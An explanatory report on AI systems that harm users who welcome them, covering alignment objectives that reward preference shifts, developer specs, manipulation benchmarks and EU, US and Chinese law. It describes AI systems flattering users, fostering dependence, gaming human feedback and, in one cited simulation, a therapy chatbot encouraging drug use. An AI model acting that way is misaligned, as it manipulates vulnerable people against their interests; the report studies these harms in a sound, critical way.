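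### Features that several accounts condemn

Corrosive influence wears down a person's judgement, abilities, relationships or civic life, even though they accept it and may enjoy it. No single theory is a reliable test for it, because each depends on a disputed idea about freedom, character or consent. The case for calling an influence corrosive is stronger when people who disagree about those ideas would object to the same feature of it.

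Influence that people consent to may still be wrong if the controller has reduced their alternatives to what he offers. Zimmerman would call such an offer coercive if the person strongly wanted the lost alternative back. Pettit counts removing an option as interference. Elster's argument gives a reason to give less weight to people's satisfaction when they have got used to having less.

Another bad sign is that the controller can, at will, withdraw or change the price of something people have come to rely on. Pettit objects to the controller having this power at all where it reaches a basic liberty, and Nozick would object once the controller used it to demand something new. A right to be notified, to appeal, or to move an AI companion's memories to another company would reduce that power without making the product less enjoyable.

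Klenk objects to a controller who chooses methods of influence only because they work. Susser and colleagues object if the controller also hides those methods. Grant would add that the controller's purpose may be illegitimate. Publishing the methods would answer only the objection from Susser and colleagues.

Influence may be most seriously wrong when it weakens the abilities people need to reconsider it, such as tolerating disagreement, making friends or going an evening without praise. Grant would count this as damage to character. Weakening these abilities also removes the main difference between a controller and a good parent, and makes a person's later consent less informative. This harm is hard to establish because the person's own testimony is in doubt. It would help to know how Jonas gets on during a month without the app, and whether he can still make a friend if he wants one.

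A companion could avoid all four features. It could explain how the company chooses its replies, let Jonas take his history elsewhere, and encourage him to accept invitations. He might still stay at home with it. His friends could think he was making a mistake, but they would have little left to blame the company for, so they would have to persuade him.

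## What an AI system should aim at when users welcome what harms them

A company that wanted to treat Jonas well would still have to choose an alignment target, the standard it trains its AI system to meet. The easiest targets to measure are how long he spends on the app, how he rates its replies and what he currently says he wants. Software can do well on all three by serving him better, but also by changing him. If he becomes lonelier, he spends more time on the app. If he gets used to praise, he gives its replies higher ratings. And if he stops wanting to see his friends, the app can keep him at home and still give him what he says he wants.

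*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. Her case is a preference shift, in which the system meant to serve a person's wants changes them.

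### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function gives the step a score. Training looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in a model with five parts:

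- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind. Each one, θ, covers whatever affects how they judge the system, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- *A*, the actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns world *s* and mind θ into *s*′ and θ′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), the score that a person in state θ would give that step.

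The fourth part lets the system's actions change the person, and the fifth lets the changed person score the same action differently. If one policy is best by the standards of every θ, the system should follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which version of the person should judge the system's actions. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them, he would always want to see them.

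The same structure describes Jonas's first week with the app, when he still saw his friends. Each evening the app can leave him to his plans or coax him to stay in and talk. Coaxing makes him attached to the app by the next evening, and an evening without coaxing makes him sociable again. The scores are invented.

| | App leaves him alone | App coaxes him |
|---|---|---|
| **Sociable Jonas** | 0 | −4 |
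| **Attached Jonas** | 0 | +3 |

Suppose this lasts five evenings and Jonas starts out sociable. Leaving him alone scores 0 whether the sociable or the attached Jonas judges. If the app coaxes him every evening and he judges each evening as it happens, the total is −4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 8. If he judges all five evenings at the end, when he is attached, the total is 15. If all five are judged by the preferences he had on the first evening, when he was still sociable, the total is −20.

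### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Applied to Jonas, they give these results:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | If he starts sociable | If he starts attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Jonas as he is each evening | Coaxes every evening | Coaxes every evening |
| **Final** | Jonas as he is at the end | Coaxes every evening | Coaxes every evening |
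| **Initial** | Jonas as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Coaxes every evening |
| **Natural shifts** | Jonas as he would have been that evening without the app | Leaves him alone | Coaxes once, then stops |
| **Constrained real-time** | Jonas as he is each evening, but the app mustn't alter how he would have developed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| **Myopic** | Jonas tonight, ignoring later evenings | Leaves him alone | Coaxes every evening |
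| **Privileged** | Whichever Jonas the designers trust | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| **ParetoUD** | Every possible Jonas, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The real-time objective favours changing Jonas as soon as the later gains outweigh the first bad evening, which here takes three evenings, even though it seems fair to let the person living through an evening judge it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models with two states of mind and a permanent change between them. Over a long enough period, the real-time objective always favours the change if the person's average score afterwards would be higher than the best average possible without it. They think recommender systems trained on long-run engagement come closest to this objective.

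The final objective permits even more manipulation, because the earlier Jonas has no say. A single evening of coaxing would score +3, since he judges it only after it has worked. Training chatbots on approval usually works similarly, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery in it may already have influenced them.

An app that judges by Jonas's initial preferences would protect him if he started out sociable, but would keep him attached if he started out that way. If he happened to become sociable again, the app would coax him back. Retraining it on his current wishes every month might not help, because an attached Jonas would ask for the same again. This objective can also lead people to stop wanting what they first wanted. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant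 talks him into becoming one and he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by his old ambition.

Designing an AI system to ignore the future removes some incentives to manipulate people but creates others. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses readers' trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for that loss. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid such clickbait.

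ParetoUD, their own proposal, applies the baseline test for an offer to every version of a person. The system may act only if each version would judge the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. For Bob and Jonas, only doing nothing passes. Even versions of a person that only manipulation could produce get a veto. If the app suggested dinner with his friends, the attached Jonas could block the suggestion, even if that version of him never existed.

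Doing nothing isn't always right. With the same numbers, the app could instead be nagging a man who hates exercise to go running. He is miserable on the first evening (−4), enjoys every run after that (+3), and would give up if the nagging stopped. Many people would now want the app to nag, so we can't tell from a formula alone which influence is good. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose case looks quite different under another story with identical mathematics.

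These tiny examples prove only that each objective can fail, not how often real systems fail this way. But ordinary feedback training can produce something similar, as it did when the simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users.

### Penalising changes in what people want

A company could keep engagement as its target and subtract a penalty for changing its users' preferences. An earlier paper by Carroll and three others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposes three steps for this. The company first trains a model on records of past users to predict how a new ranking would change people's preferences. Before releasing the ranking, it compares the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes it considers acceptable. Finally, it trains the ranking for engagement while keeping the predicted changes close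 to the safe shifts. In simulations, rankings trained with the penalty kept preference changes significantly closer to the safe shifts than rankings trained without it.

In Jonas's case, coaxing him every evening scores 8 points and leaves him attached on four evenings when he would otherwise have been sociable. With a penalty of λ for each of those evenings, the total is 8 − 4λ, so coaxing is no longer worthwhile once λ is above 2. It is still worthwhile for a company that sets λ at 1, so a small penalty might only make the manipulation look carefully considered.

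The method also needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly. If the model assumes that people click on what they value, it will treat Maria's 15 minutes of arguing as a sign that she values arguments. The company could avoid the assumption by penalising changes in clicks, but then it would no longer measure what people want.

The hardest part is choosing what to compare users' preferences with. The 2022 paper uses two comparisons: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed if the system had recommended things at random. The first treats even the changes that come with growing up as a fault. The second is a strange standard, since hardly anyone would keep using a random feed. Like the cafeteria counter, a feed has no neutral setting. Even a chronological feed, which is a more realistic comparison, favours whoever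 posts most often.

The comparison also depends on when it starts. American X users who switched back to a chronological feed kept following the activists the algorithm had led them to. A company that measured their "natural" development from the day they switched would count the algorithm's earlier influence as part of who they were. The baseline problem that arose with the price of heating therefore also applies to what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a real system, and they recommend more caution where it is hardest.

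### Norms for the role

A teacher who does the homework of any pupil who asks may be popular, but she is a bad teacher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes judging AI systems in the same way. A system that serves one person in a particular role should meet the standards of that role, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, the flattering reply about the missed birthday dinner is bad even if Maria loves it, and nobody has to work out what she would have wanted in a world without chatbots.

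Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already train on norms without calling them that. A rater who picks the less harmful of two answers is usually judging how well each meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than which one she would want for herself. The software learns an approximation of that standard from her choices. This makes the fix seem easy, because a company could keep its training method and ask raters a better question, such as what a good adviser would say to Maria instead of which reply they like.

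The proposal is less helpful when people disagree about the role. In *Tool or Companion?*, Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that warm, fluent replies lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being, which blurs the boundary between tool and companion. They consider this misleading and, especially for vulnerable users, risky. Three hours of small talk a night looks like a malfunction if Jonas's app is a tool. If it is a companion, the natural standard is a good friend, who would listen to him but also want him to have other friends.

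Someone also has to write the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them, which would give Jonas's friends a say that no rating system gives them. But an autocrat could just as easily decide that a good assistant teaches loyalty. Norms can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix their standard when the company collects the data, so the model keeps following an old standard while users and the world change. This would still happen if the company collected judgements about norms instead of preferences.

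### What the developers have written down

Several developers now publish rules for their models' behaviour, and these read more like descriptions of a role than a target to maximise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude and is used directly in training it.

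OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to change its view just to agree with the user. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. It allows Claude to be engaging in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friendship does them good.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Spec handle reliance a little differently. The constitution accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, whereas someone who relies on Claude for emotional support should also get help finding support elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. It discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally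 dependent, even if they see the assistant as a companion. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because a reader can see whether a reply disparages a user's friends. Anthropic's covers more cases but requires Claude to guess what a person would think on reflection, which is the "privileged" objective with the reflective self as the judge.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to respect users' choices while limiting harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, describes this as a balance between user autonomy and precautions. Anthropic's constitution likewise warns Claude against moralising and paternalism. Neither document specifies how much of one aim to give up for the other, and it is hard to see how one could.

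Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is mainly about keeping AI under human control. It is a draft from September 2026 and won't guide the development of Microsoft's models until 2027. According to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the code forbids models to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to resist correction and shutdown. It also requires them to show their reasoning and stay within the bounds their operators set. None of the rules IT-Online lists deals with flattery or dependence, so a companion app could follow them all and still leave Jonas without friends. Elsewhere, Microsoft has contrasted its assistant Copilot with products from companies that "optimize fully for 1:1 engagement".

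A written rule also has little effect if training encourages the opposite behavior. The February 2025 Spec already instructed the assistant to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests, yet OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o two months later.

### Tests of such conduct

A few benchmarks test whether models meet the standards in these documents. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design, such as encouraging a false sense of friendship or favouring the developer's own products. Across 14 models, an average of 48 per cent of replies showed some such pattern, but only 13 per cent showed flattery. Later that year, the group Building Humane Technology tested about 15 models on the 800 scenarios in its HumaneBench. Most did reasonably well by default, though nearly all encouraged people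 who had already been chatting for hours to continue. When the testers told the models to disregard users' wellbeing, about two thirds became actively harmful. Good default conduct therefore offers little protection from a company or government that writes its own instructions.

HumanAgencyBench, by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, measures six behaviors, including whether a model encourages learning, leaves important decisions to the user and avoids trying to change the user's values. In 2025 Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on leaving users' values alone. These results may be connected, since an assistant that questions an unwise plan can easily seem to question the values behind it. Developers need to settle this trade-off more than any other, and an overall score hides it.

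Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the scores are better evidence of what the tests can detect than of how assistants behave in December 2026. The tests also examine short exchanges, but measuring influence on preferences takes weeks and a comparison group, because Carroll and colleagues define it as a difference between how a person develops with the system and how they would have developed without it. The three-week trial of a flattering chatbot comes closer to what a benchmark should measure.

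### Paternalism, and ways to ask the user instead

Jonas could fairly object that none of these documents gives him a say. If he wants to chat and the app urges him to ring a friend, it is acting on someone else's idea of what is good for him. *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers*, a post on a philosophy newsletter, criticizes the constitution for not defining "wellbeing" and suggests naming the main theories openly. Those theories differ on whether Jonas is doing well. If wellbeing is pleasure, he is. If it is getting what one wants, he is too, once he stops wanting friends. He has lost something only under a theory that counts friendship as good whatever he thinks of it, and that theory is the most open to the charge of paternalism.

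The objection is even stronger when a state chooses the theory. A government that trained assistants to serve citizens' "true" interests would be using the privileged objective for much the same kind of control that Skinner hoped for and Huxley feared. This is a good reason to look for methods that rely on users' own judgement but collect it under better conditions.

One option is to ask people when they are calm and not using the product. This would help Maria, who knows by the next morning that she didn't want the argument. It would help Jonas less, because he is attached and would calmly ask for more of the same. He would be a better judge after a few weeks without coaxing, if he agreed to that. In the model, a single quiet evening makes him sociable again, but a real person may need far longer or never change back.

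Another method is to delay ratings. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's admission that with GPT-4o it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who rates a chatbot's draft a week after sending it knows how the recipient reacted. But a delayed rating also moves towards the final objective, since the person giving it may have changed in the meantime. Delayed ratings therefore help identify advice that turned out badly, but they miss influence that made people content with the result, as with Alice, who is happily eating fast food and would give her assistant top marks.

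If users can leave easily, for example because they have a right to move their AI companion's memories to a rival service, the decision stays with them and the company has more reason to treat them well. But this protects only people who want to leave, and companies may compete for people like Jonas by making their companions harder to give up.

The most promising method may be friction that users choose for themselves. The people who got a tool for limiting their own screen time cut their use, and nobody else decided how much was too much. But someone who sets a limit may bind a later self who has good reasons to reconsider, as Derek did about poetry. A waiting period would reduce this risk. Alice's assistant could refuse the burger tonight but drop the rule if she still wanted it gone two days later. This would give her some protection from a passing craving while still letting her change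 her mind. The assistant would have to avoid the subject during those two days, because otherwise it could use them to persuade her to keep the rule.

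## What the law forbids and what it lets through

Developers can rewrite their own rules at any time, so someone like Jonas has firm protection only where a law binds the company. Older laws on influence mostly deal with threats and lies. A court won't enforce a contract signed at gunpoint, but it will enforce one signed for a generous bonus. Legislators have tended to ban rewards only when they harm someone other than the recipient, as bribes and payments for votes do. Newer laws in the European Union, two American states and China come closer to regulating rewards that people want for themselves.

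### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices, and has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban on manipulation into four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
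3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The Commission favours a narrow reading because breaking these bans carries the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

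The second condition can be met without anyone intending to manipulate. The Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did, although a provider may escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the provider took proper precautions. The condition also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which puts the act closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues. But the Commission doesn't consider an app manipulative if it openly uses subliminal cues to teach a language to people who have agreed to them.

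Most rewards fall outside the ban because they don't meet the fourth condition. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, so a slight harm to millions of people doesn't seem to be enough. The small loss of social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of a flattering chatbot would almost certainly not be significant enough, however many people suffered it.

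### A companion app that rewards daily use

Suppose Jonas's app introduces a streak. After he uses it seven evenings in a row, his companion gets a new voice, and on unpredictable evenings it writes him an affectionate letter. The company keeps whichever timing brings the most people back.

Jonas can see the streak, which resembles a café's stamp card, and the Commission accepts that common commercial practices aren't manipulative in themselves. It is less clear that the law allows the letters, because software times them to influence him through his loneliness. But an authority would have to show that they impaired his decisions and were likely to do him significant harm, which could be difficult because he says he is happier than before.

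The guidelines give two examples of companion apps. The first uses emotional cues to make users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could end in suicide or violence, so the ban could cover it. The second has a humanlike design that makes users more engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so it is lawful. Jonas's case falls between the two, because he has lost his friends but hasn't had a breakdown. His app would probably fall outside the ban. If he became depressed, the authority would also have to separate the app's effect from that of his divorce, because a provider isn't responsible for outside causes it couldn't reasonably foresee.

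A second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, doesn't require proof that a person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. It protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The Commission says loneliness isn't such a situation, because anyone can experience it. The ban therefore wouldn't protect a man of 52 just because he is lonely, though it might protect a child of 12 because of the child's age. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards, as in Skinner's gambling schedule, so that they play compulsively.

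### A city that rewards volunteering

The ban on social scoring does not require significant harm. It applies when an AI system scores people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment". The treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as public bodies.

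The city's heating discount began as an offer under the baseline test, but the Commission instead compares people with one another. Treatment is "unfavourable" if a person fares worse than others, even if she suffers no particular harm. The ban may therefore cover rewards, since favouring some residents means treating the rest less well. The Commission's examples are places on employment programmes and priority for housing, which are scarce, so giving them to one person often means denying them to another. But it accepts an online shop that offers faster refunds to customers who rarely return things, because the privilege is proportionate and everyone else keeps the standard service.

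Suppose the city uses AI to score residents, partly on how much they volunteer. The first verdict below comes from an example in the guidelines, and the others are inferences from the guidelines.

| What the city does with the scores | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Withdraws benefits from low scorers and watches them more closely | Yes. The Commission's example of a banned scheme counts "insufficient volunteering" against residents |
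| Moves high scorers up the list for public housing | Probably. Volunteering has little to do with the need for a home, and others wait longer |
| Gives high scorers €20 off their heating | Uncertain. Heating is unrelated to volunteering, but others can still buy it at the normal price |
| Gives volunteers free entry to the museum where they help | Probably not. The reward is small and belongs to the same context |

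All these conclusions assume that the city uses AI. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If officials fix ten points for each hour of volunteering and a program adds them up, the ban probably doesn't apply even to the scheme in the first row, though data protection and equality law would still apply. Many Chinese city schemes seem to be this simple, so a European city could copy their point tables and stay outside the ban. If the city instead used software to estimate how civic-minded people are from their payments and posts, it would have to show that the data were relevant and the treatment proportionate.

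Enforcement is also less certain against governments than against companies. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined and how much, and the act doesn't cover AI used only for national security.

### Addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms, and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In 2024 the European Commission used the Act against a reward scheme in TikTok Lite, a version of the video app launched in France and Spain. The scheme gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and let them exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings in April because TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU, so the Commission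 never had to decide whether a platform may reward adults for watching.

In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, because the company hadn't done enough about the harm they could cause, including to vulnerable adults. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it. The Commission is also examining Snapchat's design, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

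The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover any business that sells to consumers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Act and the EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

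The proposal would ban paid loot boxes (bundles of unknown prizes in video games) for anyone under 18. Adults could still buy them, but games would have to disclose the odds and let players turn loot boxes off. More generally, services would have to let users disable any feature whose designers intended it to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

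Two definitions could matter more to Jonas than the off switch. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, and that personal circumstances could make someone vulnerable. A company could then break the law by manipulating Jonas into staying for a third hour, even if he spent no more money. Consumer law also lacks the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. But his circumstances must be grave enough to impair his judgement, and it isn't clear that a divorce two years ago would qualify.

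The proposal may deal with companion apps directly. The day before publication, the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) relayed reports that a leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong use. But the Commission has left out some earlier ideas. Its preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

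In the United States, juries have acted before Congress. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling, because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles case was an early test for thousands of similar claims, but its verdict doesn't bind other courts. Both cases were also about harm to minors, and an adult who started using Instagram at 40 would find it much harder to argue that she couldn't have known what she was choosing.

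### Companion chatbots in America and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must watch for signs that a user is thinking of suicide or self-harm and refer that user to crisis services. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person. Jonas, who talks for three hours an evening, would get one reminder at the start and perhaps another at the end.

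California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have a plan for users at risk of suicide, and to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must remind users to take a break every three hours, but only users they know are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law therefore deals mainly with deception and emergencies, and does not restrict Jonas's streak or letters.

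China has gone further in limiting users' dependence on AI. Its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. Under the draft, providers couldn't design services to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent. They had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let users leave when they asked to. The last rule would stop companion apps from responding to goodbyes with the pleas and hints that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

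These rules restrain companies, while China's ministries keep adding rewards for people they consider trustworthy. The government may simply want to protect citizens from harmful products, and it may also dislike private companies having so much emotional influence. Either way, limits on dependence don't stop the state from using AI companions to encourage loyalty, and the draft told providers to follow "core socialist values".

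### Whom the laws bind

| Law | Whom it binds | What it does for adults who consent |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, manipulation** | Companies and public bodies | Protects them if significant harm is likely |
| **AI Act, social scoring** | Companies and public bodies | Protects them whether or not they consent |
| **Digital Services Act** | Online platforms | Bans manipulative interfaces and makes the largest platforms reduce risks |
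| **Digital Fairness Act (proposed)** | Businesses | Lets them switch off compulsive features |
| **New York and California laws** | Companion operators | Require disclosure and help in a crisis |
| **China's rules on humanlike AI** | Service providers | Limit dependence |

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that restrains governments that reward citizens, and only when they use AI. The laws protect children with outright bans, while adults mostly get information, a way to leave and protection from serious harm. The main dispute in Europe is whether adults who like a product should get more protection than that.

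Opponents of regulating addictive design for adults argue that the problem can't be defined. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers "addictive design" a made-up category. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a rule against "excessive" use could equally apply to books and television. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) adds that a new act would duplicate existing laws on addictive features. The argument from respect also applies, because an official who redesigned Jonas's app for his own good would be overruling his choice about how to spend his evenings.

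Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), however, argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that such features follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies have far more power and information than their users. On this view, a person's consent doesn't settle the matter. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says this figure includes the value of lost time, though a defender of choice would reply that time someone enjoyed wasn't lost.

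ITIF's objection is much stronger against a ban than against an off switch. Letting people turn off automatic playback doesn't require diagnosing an addiction, and those who like it can leave it on. Allcott and colleagues' screen-time experiment suggests that some adults want this kind of help. But Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), complains that the proposal still leaves too much to users. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) instead proposes that features which encourage people to spend time or money should stay off until users turn them on.

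Research on retirement savings showed that defaults strongly affect what people choose, so turning these features off by default would probably affect many more people than an off switch, while leaving them the same options. Companies would have a strong incentive to pester users to turn the features back on, though the proposed act's rule against designs that undermine its protections might help. Maria would probably benefit. Jonas would probably turn the streak back on, and the law would have to overrule a choice he has made twice to protect him further, because no switch can separate him from the conversation, which he likes most.
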